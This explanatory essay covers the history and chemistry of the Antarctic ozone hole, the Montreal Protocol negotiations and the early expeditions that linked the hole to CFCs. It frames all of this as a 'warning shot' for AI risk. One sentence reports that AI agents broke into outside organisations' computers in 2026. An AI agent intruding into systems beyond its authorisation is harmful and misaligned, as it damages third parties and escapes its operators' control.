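# The Antarctic ozone hole as a warning shot: how it tightened CFC controls, and whether AI will give a comparable warning

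## CFCs, the ozone layer and the idea of a warning shot

The Antarctic ozone hole is a severe thinning of the ozone layer that returns over Antarctica each southern spring. British scientists reported it in May 1985. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable industrial gases that manufacturers then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Between 1987 and 1992 governments agreed first to cut production of these gases and then to end it. The hole therefore seems a good example of a warning shot, meaning an event that makes a larger future danger plain to the public and policymakers before the worst harm occurs. How good an example it is depends on the chemistry and on what governments had already done when scientists reported the hole.

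### What the ozone layer does

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and ends at about 50. Ozone forms there when ultraviolet light from the sun splits an oxygen molecule into two atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule.

The atmosphere contains very little ozone. Even where ozone is densest, only a few thousand of every billion air molecules are ozone, according to Salawitch, McBride and colleagues (2023) in *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, the lay summary that accompanies the United Nations' scientific assessments. If all of it were brought down to the ground, it would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick. Scientists express that thickness as 300 Dobson units, the standard unit for total ozone above a point on the ground.

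Those 3 millimetres of ozone absorb all of the sun's most energetic ultraviolet light (UV-C) and most of the next band (UV-B). The UV-B that gets through raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, suppresses the immune system, and damages crops and single-celled organisms. Less ozone means more UV-B at the surface, which is why people became concerned about the CFCs in spray cans.

### What CFCs were for

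Chemists first made CFCs in 1928 as refrigerator coolants. The older refrigerants were flammable, corrosive and toxic, sometimes fatally, so a gas that reacted with almost nothing looked like a large improvement. DuPont then found that CFCs also made an ideal propellant. By 1968 annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's teaching text *Scientific Research*. Other industries used CFCs in car air conditioners, for cleaning electronic parts and for blowing foam. According to Rowland's *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (2006), demand grew by 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1975, which amounts to a roughly elevenfold increase. Halons, a related family, went into fire extinguishers. They release bromine, which is about 60 times as effective as chlorine, atom for atom, at destroying ozone.

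The question of where all this gas went came up almost by accident. The British scientist James Lovelock had built an extremely sensitive gas detector, and in 1971 he took air samples on a voyage from England to Antarctica. Every sample contained CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, which has no known natural source. The concentrations were only 40 to 70 parts per trillion, but over the whole lower atmosphere they added up to roughly all the CFC-11 that industry had ever made, so apparently very little was removing it.

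F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements in 1972 and wondered what eventually happened to the molecules. Mario Molina joined him as a postdoctoral researcher the next year and chose the problem from several options. By Rowland's account, neither had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry.

The lower atmosphere ordinarily cleans itself in three ways. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as molecular chlorine in about an hour. Rain washes out soluble gases such as hydrogen chloride within months. Most molecules with a carbon-hydrogen bond react with hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of water. CFCs are transparent to the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, hardly dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes them. They drift for decades until air currents carry them to an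 altitude of around 30 kilometres, above more than 98 per cent of the atmosphere. There the ultraviolet light has enough energy to break the molecule and release a chlorine atom.

### How one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules

What the chlorine does next was the alarming part of the hypothesis that Molina and Rowland published in *Nature* in 1974. It takes two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

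ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first, a chlorine atom removes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygens pair up, and the chlorine comes out free again. Add the two lines together and the chlorine cancels:

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

These reactions remove one ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom that would normally have formed another. The chlorine atom is a catalyst, so it is left unchanged and can repeat the process.

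How many times the cycle repeats depends on what interrupts it. Rowland notes that a free chlorine atom in the middle stratosphere is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, which ties the chlorine up in hydrogen chloride. Each atom therefore destroys about 1,000 ozone molecules before it is tied up, but hydroxyl later frees it from the hydrogen chloride and the cycle restarts. Chlorine is also stored temporarily in chlorine nitrate, which sunlight breaks up. The destruction ends permanently only when the slow circulation of the stratosphere, which takes several years, brings the chlorine down to where rain can remove it.

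Estimates of how many ozone molecules each chlorine atom destroys vary. Salawitch and colleagues write of "many thousands", while the International Institute for Sustainable Development's explainer *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) repeats a US Environmental Protection Agency figure of over 100,000. At Rowland's figure of a thousand per run, an atom would have to restart about a hundred times to reach the higher estimate. Some cycles also destroy no ozone overall, because when chlorine monoxide meets nitric oxide instead of an oxygen atom, the products go on to re-form the lost ozone. The order of magnitude matters more here than the exact number, because it explains how chlorine at a few parts per billion can noticeably deplete ozone at a few thousand parts per billion.

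Some of the chlorine in the stratosphere comes from natural sources, mostly methyl chloride, a gas that oceans and burning vegetation give off. A century ago, natural chlorine there amounted to no more than about 0.6 parts per billion. Molina and Rowland calculated that if emissions of the two main CFCs continued at their 1972 rate until the middle of the twenty-first century, CFC concentrations would reach several parts per billion and total ozone would fall by 10 per cent or more.

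This was still a calculation, and in 1974 nobody had measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere, let alone ozone loss caused by chlorine. The calculation covered only reactions between gases. The two chemists acknowledged that almost nothing was known about reactions on the surfaces of particles, which turned out to be the ones that matter over Antarctica.

### Why the damage outlasts the emissions

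The lifetime of a gas is the time it takes for about 63 per cent of it to disappear from the atmosphere. If the lifetime is τ years, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/τ). Salawitch and colleagues give lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, well within the ranges the Irvine group calculated in the 1970s. If emissions stopped, about 38 per cent of the CFC-11 in the air and 61 per cent of the CFC-12 would remain after fifty years.

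By the same arithmetic, a freeze on emissions is much weaker than it sounds. If emissions stay constant, a gas accumulates until yearly losses match yearly releases, which happens when the air holds one lifetime's worth of emissions. In the early 1970s the air held about five years' worth of CFC-11 and CFC-12 emissions. Holding production at the 1972 rate would therefore have raised the amount of CFC-11 in the air about tenfold and of CFC-12 about twentyfold. (Molina and Rowland, using rougher lifetimes, put the range at ten to thirty.) Halving emissions would have halved these final amounts, but they would still have been several times the early-1970s level.

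Later measurements confirm this. Legal production of CFCs ended worldwide in January 2010, apart from a few small exemptions, but the atmosphere contained only 2.8 per cent less CFC-12 in 2020 than in 1993, partly because old refrigerators and foams continue to leak. Methyl chloroform, a solvent with an atmospheric lifetime of five years, fell by 99 per cent over the same period.

The hole is expected to recover on a similar timetable. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole. The 2022 assessment it cites projects that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066. Recovery is uneven, however. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*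 (2026), drawing on US government data, reports that the hole reached 10.5 million square miles in September 2026. The researchers attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the air over the pole in winter. They also estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 peak.

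CFCs take years to rise from the ground to the altitude where they break up, so some of the gas that will damage the ozone layer is always still on its way. Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that if an effect on ozone ever became visible, it would probably get worse for some time afterwards. A government that waited for visible ozone loss before acting would therefore probably face more of it. They also warned that recovery could take as long as the lifetimes of the gases, even if emissions fell.

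### Where governments stood in early 1985

Regulation moved slowly over the next decade. By early 1985, a handful of countries, including the United States, had banned CFCs in most spray cans but left other uses largely unregulated. International efforts had made more progress on research than on limits. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for ozone research and monitoring in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a treaty.

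The result was the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted on 22 March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but it didn't limit any chemical. The convention needed twenty ratifications and took effect only in September 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol, which it was supposed to prepare for.

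The resolution that accompanied the Vienna convention was probably more consequential than the convention itself. In it, delegates asked UNEP to continue negotiating a protocol to control CFCs and to aim for agreement by 1987. The hole became public about two months later. Popular accounts tend to blur this sequence. IISD opens with a world "struck with fear" by the hole and a swift reaction, although the same page later lists the steps taken in 1977 and 1981. Governments already had a negotiation under way and a target date when they learned of the hole, but they had not agreed on how much to cut CFCs, or whether to cut them at all, and a warning could still influence those decisions.

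### What makes a warning shot work

Many events precede a disaster and resemble it on a small scale, but most of them change nothing. Suppose a driver presses the brake in a car park, the pedal sinks to the floor and the car rolls gently into a rubbish bin. The event is legible, which means that people outside the field can understand its significance. A mechanic then finds a leak in a brake line that a garage fitted last month. This makes the event attributable as well, because evidence ties it to a particular cause and to the people responsible. The driver has not yet reached the motorway, so there is still time to act.

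Each of these can fail while the other two hold. An amber warning light may come on early and point to the right part, but the driver ignores it because the symbol is unfamiliar. A brake pedal that goes soft once and then works normally at the garage is frightening, but it gives the mechanic nothing to repair. If the brake line first fails on a mountain descent, everyone understands what happened and investigators find the leak, but too late to help anyone except other drivers.

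A warning shot doesn't have to hurt anyone. It can be a small harm, like the bump in the car park, but it can also be a measurement, as when an inspector finds the brake pads worn almost through, or a demonstration, as when a test driver makes the brakes fail on a closed track. Measurements and demonstrations can come earlier than harm and do less damage, but outsiders have to trust the instrument or the experimenter. The warning about the ozone hole was a measurement. In 1985 the British team published a series of low readings from an instrument on the ground, with no count of people injured by the extra ultraviolet light.

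CFCs are unusual on two of the three questions, attribution and time. Attribution began early because chemists had suspected CFCs eleven years before anyone saw the damage, although the damage appeared in a place and at a scale that their calculations had not predicted. There was also less time to act than there seemed to be, because when gases last 50 or 100 years, a warning that comes well before the worst harm may still come after much of that harm has become unavoidable.

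It is not yet known whether a dangerous AI system would produce a warning of this kind before it did something irreversible. The warning would have to be an event that legislators could understand, that investigators could trace to a cause and a responsible developer, and that left time to tighten controls. In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that take many steps with software tools to reach a goal, broke into outside organisations' computers. For the first time, the question can be examined using real events.

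## The 1985 hole and the Montreal cuts of 1987

The low readings came from Halley Bay, a British research station on a floating ice shelf at 75 degrees south. Staff there had measured ozone since the late 1950s, originally to help forecast the weather and test theories about how air circulates. For two decades the readings were unremarkable. In the early 1980s the British Antarctic Survey, which runs the station, considered ending the measurements to save money. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three scientists who found the ozone loss, later said the measurements survived partly by luck, according to Klimazwiebel's *ozone hole 25 years* (2010).

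### The record from Halley Bay

The station's instrument was a Dobson spectrophotometer, a design from the 1920s. It compares the sun's brightness at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one it absorbs weakly, and the difference gives the amount of ozone overhead. It works best with the sun well above the horizon, so the observing season runs from the end of August, after the polar night, to mid-April, according to NERC's *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985*.

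Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. October ozone at Halley first dropped below 200 Dobson units in 1983, according to RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. The British Antarctic Survey now counts any area below 220 units as an ozone hole. Richard Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, put the fall since the 1960s at about 40 per cent, which implies an earlier October level of a little over 300 units. The ozone recovered towards the end of each spring.

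Joseph Farman, who led the team, decided to publish only after the falls of 1983 and 1984 were even larger than the earlier ones. EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* recounts that a second British station, about a thousand miles away, had by then also recorded a spring decline. This made a faulty instrument at Halley an unlikely explanation. Delays at both the survey and NASA held up the news. The survey had a backlog of unprocessed readings. NASA's satellite had recorded the same low values in October 1983, but its scientists only began processing them in August 1984 and then had to rule out a faulty sensor.

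The team blamed chlorine, partly because the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, which led them to look for a chemical cause. They also plotted October ozone alongside the concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12, with the CFC scale inverted so that both sets of points fell together. The graph was dramatic, but it showed only a correlation, and many other things had also increased since the 1950s.

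Farman and colleagues suggested that the Antarctic stratosphere is uniquely sensitive to added chlorine because it stays very cold from midwinter until several weeks after the spring equinox. They thought the chlorine would act mainly by changing the balance between nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, two gases that help determine how much chlorine is free to attack ozone and how much is held in compounds that do not attack it. They argued that this change, together with the unusual way ultraviolet light reaches the polar stratosphere, could account for the ozone loss. They were right about the chlorine and the importance of cold, but later expeditions showed that the crucial reactions happen on cloud particles.

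### Why the models had not predicted it

Forecasts at the time came largely from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculate only how conditions change with height. Modellers usually set that column at 30 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Cairo, so the models left out Antarctica's months-long night and the ring of winds that seals its air off from warmer air. They predicted that total ozone would change little for at least another decade. Farman and colleagues complained that people often accepted such results by default as global estimates.

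The loss was also at an unexpected height. Clarkson, of the New Zealand Meteorological Service, noted that scientists soon placed it in the lower stratosphere, which did not fit the established theories of how chlorine destroys ozone. The second step of the cycle that Molina and Rowland had described needs a single oxygen atom to free the chlorine from chlorine monoxide. Ultraviolet light makes many of these atoms high in the stratosphere but few lower down, especially under a low spring sun. The known cycle should therefore have been slow where the ozone was vanishing. Either something else was freeing the chlorine, or chlorine was not responsible for the loss.

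The failed forecast helped both sides of the argument that followed. It showed that the models could badly underestimate ozone loss, which was a reason to be more cautious than their results implied. But the models were also the only accepted link between CFCs and ozone loss, and because they could not reproduce the hole, nobody had yet, strictly speaking, tied it to CFCs.

### From a graph to a hole

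The paper drew little attention at first. Farman recalled getting hardly any response until the American embassy in London telephoned to say that Robert Watson, a British scientist working for NASA, was bringing over some satellite maps. They met in October 1985. On 7 November, *The New York Times* printed one of the maps with an article by its science reporter Walter Sullivan. According to RealClimate, this was the first public use of the word "hole", which Rowland had apparently coined some months earlier. The British team had not used the term, and Klimazwiebel notes that referees objected when NASA's scientists wanted to use it in their own paper in 1986.

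The referees' objection was reasonable, since some ozone always remains. The way NASA drew its maps did much to create the impression of a hole. In *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, Grevsmühl and Briday (2023) describe how the agency's scientists took about 140,000 measurements a day, joined equal values with contour lines and sorted them into a few wide bands, each a different colour. The wide bands made a gradual change in ozone look like an object with an edge. Sullivan's article made the loss easier to grasp by giving ozone as a thickness, less than 0.19 centimetres (190 Dobson units) at the centre.

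The maps showed the ozone loss as a patch as large as the continent on a recognisable globe, while a graph from one station showed only a local oddity. The historical essay *The Creation of Global Imaginaries* credits the contour maps and the "hole" metaphor together with turning a local depletion into a global risk. NASA also animated the maps, and American viewers saw the animations in February 1987 in "The Hole in the Sky", an episode of the science series *Nova*. British viewers saw the same programme on 3 September, days before the final session in Montreal.

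The public reaction is easy to overstate. Grevsmühl and Briday argue that the images were influential, but found that only a handful appeared before the treaty and that the press gave ozone much less attention than the Challenger disaster or Chernobyl. Still, from late 1985 a newspaper reader who knew no chemistry could understand that something was wrong with the sky over Antarctica.

### The road to Montreal

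The mandate for a treaty came from the resolution that accompanied the Vienna Convention. The United States and its allies introduced the resolution at the last moment. European industry opposed it, and Benedick described many other governments as "at best unenthusiastic" (quoted in Central College's *ozone diplomacy*, 2019). The resolution also required UNEP to hold a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls before formal talks, which began in December 1986.

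The United States sought a 95 per cent cut in global CFC production. Well before the talks, Suzanne Butcher, a State Department official, drafted instructions for American embassies to promote the cut, according to ADST's *From Domestic Pains to Global Gains*, a profile from an archive of diplomats' recollections. The twelve-nation European Community was the main opponent. In Benedick's account, its position relied heavily on the claims of a few chemical companies, and his delegation once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Japan also resisted, and so did the Soviet Union, which wanted room for factories it had already planned. Developing countries were mostly absent, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

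Much of the bargaining concerned what to count. The Europeans wanted to limit production alone. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports

Robert Reinstein, who negotiated these articles for the United States, explained the stakes in an ADST oral history. Europe exported about 40 per cent of its output. Suppose it makes 100 units, uses 60 and exports 40, and a treaty then halves production to 50. Europe could stop exporting and cut its own use by only a sixth, while its customers would lose their entire supply. A limit on consumption would prevent this but would also let other producers take over the export market.

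Over dinner and beer, Reinstein and a European counterpart agreed that the solution was to control both. Each had instructions to hold his ground, so neither could propose it. They persuaded a Swedish delegate to do so and then pretended to find the idea interesting. The Europeans accepted it fairly easily, but by Reinstein's account he was still overriding objections from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the week of the final session.

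Meanwhile, a more serious fight had broken out in Washington. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released many of the papers about it. The State Department and the EPA wanted a freeze, a 20 per cent cut and then an automatic further cut of 30 per cent. A group around the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, opposed the second cut and began to reopen the debate over the science. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow who favoured a freeze, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the evidence against CFCs justified a phase-down.

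The State Department answered that a treaty requiring only a 20 per cent cut might be worse than none, because it would give a false sense of having done enough. It also argued, more practically, that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to cut CFCs in the United States alone, and American companies would bear costs that their competitors did not.

In May the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first been sceptical, estimated in a cost-benefit analysis that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. The further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives and also appeared to be worth its cost. On 18 June, before meeting his advisers, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within a week he had initialled every option that the State Department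 and the EPA supported.

Nobody has fully explained the change. Benedick credited Secretary of State George Shultz for working behind the scenes. The National Security Archive also points to the economists' figures and to the Iran-Contra hearings, which had weakened the administration's conservatives that month.

### What the governments agreed

Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons. The parties agreed to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut both to 20 per cent below those levels from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below from mid-1998. For halons, they agreed only to a freeze, from 1992. Halons were potent ozone destroyers, but the Americans and the Soviets both wanted to keep them for military use.

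Developing countries received a ten-year delay if their consumption per person stayed below a set limit. Reinstein estimated that industrialised countries accounted for about 90 per cent of consumption, so the concession seemed small at the time. To discourage countries from staying out and selling cheaper goods made with CFCs, the treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties. It also provided for restrictions on products that contained the chemicals and for a study of whether to restrict products made using them, such as electronics. Reinstein had South Korea particularly in mind. Non-parties could avoid these restrictions by showing that they were taking equivalent measures.

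The parties also had to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from independent panels of experts. Benedick regarded the treaty as a process for narrowing uncertainty and adjusting the limits to match, and the review clause made that possible. The clause mattered because a 50 per cent cut was too small to stop the gases from accumulating. Governments could accept that cut without agreeing on whether it was enough, because they would reconsider the limits in light of new evidence at each review.

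Accounts differ on whether 24 or 46 states signed the protocol. Almost certainly, 24 signed on the day itself, along with the European Community. The protocol stayed open for signature for another year, and the total by the end of that period was 46. The figure of 24 fits Reagan's diary, where he wrote two days after the signing of an agreement "with 23 Nations", which makes 24 with the United States.

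### Whether the hole moved the negotiators

Popular histories tend to credit the hole for the Montreal Protocol. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that international efforts to regulate CFCs made little progress until the hole was discovered, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the protocol as "spurred on" by it. The order of events suggests that the hole made a difference, but the timing alone doesn't show it, because the governments were meeting a target they had set at Vienna.

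Benedick, who led the American delegation, maintained that the ozone hole played no part in the negotiations. He told the Senate in 2005 that most scientists at the time considered it an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. There was also little other visible damage. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the available ground-level readings of ultraviolet light showed a decrease. By his account, governments acted on a theory about the future.

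Negotiators had a good tactical reason to leave the hole out of their case for controls, because a case that rested on it would fail if the cause turned out to be the weather. That was still possible in early 1987, when some scientists attributed the loss to changes in atmospheric circulation or to the solar cycle, and the available data were not enough to show which theory was right, as NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, later wrote. Even some people who wanted strict controls saw the hole as a liability. Debora MacKenzie, a journalist at *New Scientist*, complained in September 1987 that the *Nova* programme had built its case around a phenomenon that "may not have anything to do with CFCs", when the evidence for ozone loss elsewhere was better.

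The documents support Benedick too. Edward Parson, a policy scholar who studied the negotiations, found that all the records of the talks and of the scientific advice to them were consistent with the claim that negotiators did not consider the hole. Parson's *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* reports that the Antarctic question was first resolved the year after the protocol. The economists' memo also supports Benedick. It counted American skin cancer deaths, which depend on the ozone over the United States, so the most influential analysis in Washington needed only the forecasts of global ozone loss.

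The opposing case starts from the fact that negotiators can know about something they leave out of the record. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* that the outcome depended on how the participants framed and interpreted the science, an argument that India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* summarises. In her view, the hole created "a sense of crisis" that favoured those who already wanted to act. Peter Haas, another political scientist, gave more weight to an informal network of scientists, officials and diplomats who trusted the atmospheric science and believed in acting before proof was complete. His explanation depends less on the hole, although such a network would have been well placed to use it.

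Some of the participants' memories support Litfin. One delegate told researchers that Watson showed pictures of the hole in presentations at the start of the negotiations. The delegate compared the decision to exclude the hole to a judge striking a remark from the record after the jury has heard it: "it's in their brain". Watson said in an interview that the images had an important effect, especially on the European delegates. Grevsmühl and Briday base much of their argument on such testimony and concede that nobody can measure the effect. Reinstein, too, called the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations".

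None of these witnesses is ideal. Watson was judging the impact of his own slides. Reinstein was speaking years later, and in the same interview he dated the 50 per cent cut to 1992, although the treaty set it for 1998. Benedick wanted governments to act on climate change before the proof was complete, and Montreal is a better precedent for that if the hole played no part.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since Benedick describes what negotiators could use as an argument and Litfin describes the mood in which they argued. But almost any outcome can seem to confirm a claim about mood, so a better check is who changed position, and when. Hodel's allies were still disputing the basic science more than a year after the *New York Times* map, and the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union were still resisting the second round of cuts in 1987. When resistance did give way, more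 specific explanations were usually available, such as the economists' figures in Washington or the compromise on production and consumption in the talks.

The hole may have mattered more to governments that were already willing to act. The United States adopted its 95 per cent position in 1986, when the maps were already circulating among officials and scientists. But it had pushed for a protocol at Vienna two months before the British paper appeared, and it faced pressure from the courts at home. The hole could have led the United States to seek a near-total cut instead of a modest one, but no published document shows that it did.

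The size of the cut is some evidence that the delegates had not accepted that CFCs caused the hole. The hole had opened at the chlorine levels of the early 1980s, and chlorine would continue to rise even with emissions at half the 1986 rate. If the delegates had blamed CFCs, a 50 per cent cut would have been very hard to defend, because it would have meant knowingly making the hole worse. The cut is easy to understand as a compromise between governments that wanted 95 per cent and governments that wanted little more than a freeze. It could also be justified without Antarctica, because on the economists' figures the freeze and the first 20 per cent would prevent about 93 per cent of the deaths that the whole package would, and the last 30 per cent still seemed worth paying for.

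So the 50 per cent figure limits how much the hole can have counted as evidence. It is a much weaker guide to how far the hole made governments willing to reach a deal, because nobody knows what they would have signed without the hole. They might have stopped at 20 per cent, or at a freeze. Most likely, the hole made it harder to leave Montreal without a treaty but did little to determine the numbers in it.

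In September 1987 scientists could see the ozone hole but had not yet established its cause. One American team had written in July that there was little doubt chlorine was involved, but the negotiators had no agreed finding to rely on. Research aircraft were sampling the air over Antarctica while the negotiators settled the final compromises in Montreal, and the first results came out two weeks after the signing.

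## How the hole was traced to CFCs, 1986 to 1988

In September 1987, scientists sent aircraft over Antarctica to decide between three explanations of the ozone hole, only one of which involved CFCs. If either of the others was right, the hole was a natural fluctuation, and a treaty on CFCs would not shrink it.

### Sun, wind or chlorine

Linwood Callis, a NASA scientist, and a colleague thought the sun was responsible. Solar activity peaks about every eleven years and had done so in 1979. In their view, the active sun had produced large amounts of nitrogen oxides high above the stratosphere, which then sank into the lower stratosphere over the pole. Nitric oxide (NO) destroys ozone in a cycle much like chlorine's:

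NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Under this theory, the hole should contain unusually large amounts of nitrogen oxides. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues point out in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes* that it should also come and go with the solar cycle. The second step needs a free oxygen atom, so the theory, like the known chlorine cycle, had trouble explaining ozone loss so low in the stratosphere.

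Mark Schoeberl, also at NASA, was among those who suspected a change in the winds. Most of the ozone over the poles forms at lower latitudes, and the winter circulation carries it towards the pole and downwards. If the air over Antarctica rose in spring instead of sinking, ozone-poor air from below would take its place. A rise of about 5 kilometres during September would be enough, but at only 2 millimetres per second it would be too slow to measure directly.

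Several mechanisms could have produced such a rise. One group suggested that particles from the El Chichón volcano, which erupted in Mexico in 1982, had warmed the polar air. Jerry Mahlman and Stephen Fels, who worked at a NOAA laboratory, suggested that weaker atmospheric waves had left the air colder than usual at the end of winter, so the returning sun made it rise.

Some evidence supported these ideas. The loss was confined to a layer between about 12 and 24 kilometres, where winds largely determine how much ozone there is. From 1979 to 1982, ozone in the ring around Antarctica rose during September and October while ozone inside the ring fell. The total south of 44 degrees barely changed, as if the ozone had moved rather than been destroyed. The lower stratosphere over Antarctica had also become colder in October and November, which suggested a shift in climate.

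But the hole could equally have caused the cooling. Ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. In one of the models that Hartmann and colleagues describe, a loss of this size made the layer about 4 °C colder in October, roughly what the measurements showed. A better test was to measure gases that come from the ground. Nitrous oxide (N₂O) and CFCs become scarcer with height in the stratosphere, because ultraviolet light destroys them higher up. If air was rising into the hole from below, the amounts of these gases in the hole should have increased as the ozone fell.

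To account for the speed of the loss, the chlorine theory required close to 1 part per billion of chlorine monoxide (ClO), far more than existing models allowed. It also required nitrogen oxides to be scarce, whereas the solar theory required them to be abundant. In 1985 nobody could convincingly explain how so much chlorine could become active, or how it could destroy ozone without a supply of free oxygen atoms.

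### How the polar chemistry works

Chemists filled both gaps within about two years. In 1986 Susan Solomon of NOAA worked with Rowland and others on an explanation that relied on clouds. In 1987 Mario Molina and Luisa Molina described the missing cycle. The process starts in the darkness of the polar winter, months before any ozone is lost.

In the north, mountains and continents create large atmospheric waves that often break up the polar vortex in midwinter. The southern hemisphere has fewer of these obstacles, so the vortex around Antarctica can survive until late November, about two months further into spring. Inside the vortex, without sunlight or warm air from outside, temperatures between 10 and 20 kilometres fall to between −83 and −93 °C.

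The stratosphere is normally too dry for clouds, but they form at these temperatures. Particles of frozen nitric acid and water appear at about −78 °C, and ice particles at about −84 °C. These clouds provide the surfaces missing from the earlier models.

Most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is normally locked up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). On a cloud particle the two react with each other:

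ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particle, and the molecular chlorine (Cl₂) escapes into the air. This only matters if it happens quickly. In 1987 Mario Molina and colleagues found that hydrogen chloride dissolves readily into ice and moves about freely within it. When chlorine nitrate hit ice containing hydrogen chloride, at least one collision in twenty produced a reaction. In earlier laboratory work on similar reactions, the figure was between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, which had suggested that the reaction would be slow.

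A rough formula shows how much difference this makes. The time the reaction takes is about

t = 1 / (k × v × g)

Here k measures how strongly the cloud dims light, which indicates its surface area. The speed of the gas molecules is v, about 10,000 centimetres per second, and g is the fraction of collisions that lead to a reaction. For typical polar clouds, k is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per centimetre. The conversion then takes between six hours and a little over two days if g is one in twenty, but at least three years if g is one in a hundred thousand.

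The clouds also remove nitrogen compounds from the air. Nitrogen dioxide would normally combine with ClO to form chlorine nitrate again, which would make the chlorine inactive. But the nitrogen compounds end up as nitric acid inside the cloud particles, and the largest particles fall at about 2 kilometres a week, taking the acid with them. By the end of winter the air contains plenty of active chlorine and little that could deactivate it.

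When the sun returns, it splits the molecular chlorine into atoms, and these start to attack ozone. The known cycle would soon stall for lack of loose oxygen atoms. In the cycle that the Molinas proposed, two molecules of ClO combine with each other instead:

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → Cl + ClOO

ClOO → Cl + O₂

Both chlorine atoms come out free, and the overall result is

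2 O₃ → 3 O₂

The cycle does not need free oxygen atoms, so it can run in the lower stratosphere when the sun is low. One step requires two ClO molecules to meet, so its rate is proportional to the square of the ClO concentration. A hundredfold increase in ClO makes that step ten thousand times faster. This helps to explain why the cycle could destroy so much ozone over Antarctica while having little effect over Europe.

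In 1988 it was still uncertain whether the cycle destroyed ozone, because that depended on how sunlight splits Cl₂O₂. If it broke back into two ClO molecules, no ozone would be lost overall. Early laboratory results suggested that it split in the way that destroys ozone, but Hartmann and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and somewhat indirect. Other chemists proposed cycles in which ClO reacts with bromine monoxide or a hydrogen compound, and these might also have contributed to the loss.

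The destruction ends when the vortex breaks up and air rich in nitrogen oxides mixes in.

The hole's sudden appearance was also puzzling. Chlorine in the stratosphere had probably doubled in about fifteen years, which could not by itself explain a 50 per cent loss of ozone. Steven Wofsy, a Harvard atmospheric scientist, and colleagues suggested a threshold. In their scheme, each molecule of hydrogen chloride that reacts uses up two of nitrogen dioxide. As long as there is less than half as much hydrogen chloride as nitrogen oxides, the hydrogen chloride runs out first, and the remaining nitrogen oxides tie up the chlorine. Above that level, the nitrogen oxides run out first and the chlorine stays active. Chlorine could therefore have risen for decades with little effect on Antarctic ozone, then crossed the threshold in the mid to late 1970s. Nobody had yet tested this with a full model of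 the previous twenty years.

### McMurdo, 1986

Solomon led the first expedition to look for these gases. Her team arrived at McMurdo, an American base in Antarctica, in August 1986. CFC manufacturers provided part of the funding. A radio receiver picked up the faint emission from ClO, and other instruments identified gases by the wavelengths of sunlight and moonlight that each one absorbs.

During September the team found about 1 part per billion of ClO in the lower stratosphere, roughly the amount the chlorine theory required. Chlorine dioxide, which forms when ClO reacts with bromine monoxide, was also far more abundant than at middle latitudes. Hydrogen chloride was scarce in early September but had more than tripled by 24 October, as expected if the clouds had converted it during the winter and the chlorine was now returning to inactive forms. Nitrogen dioxide was scarce, which was evidence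 against the solar theory.

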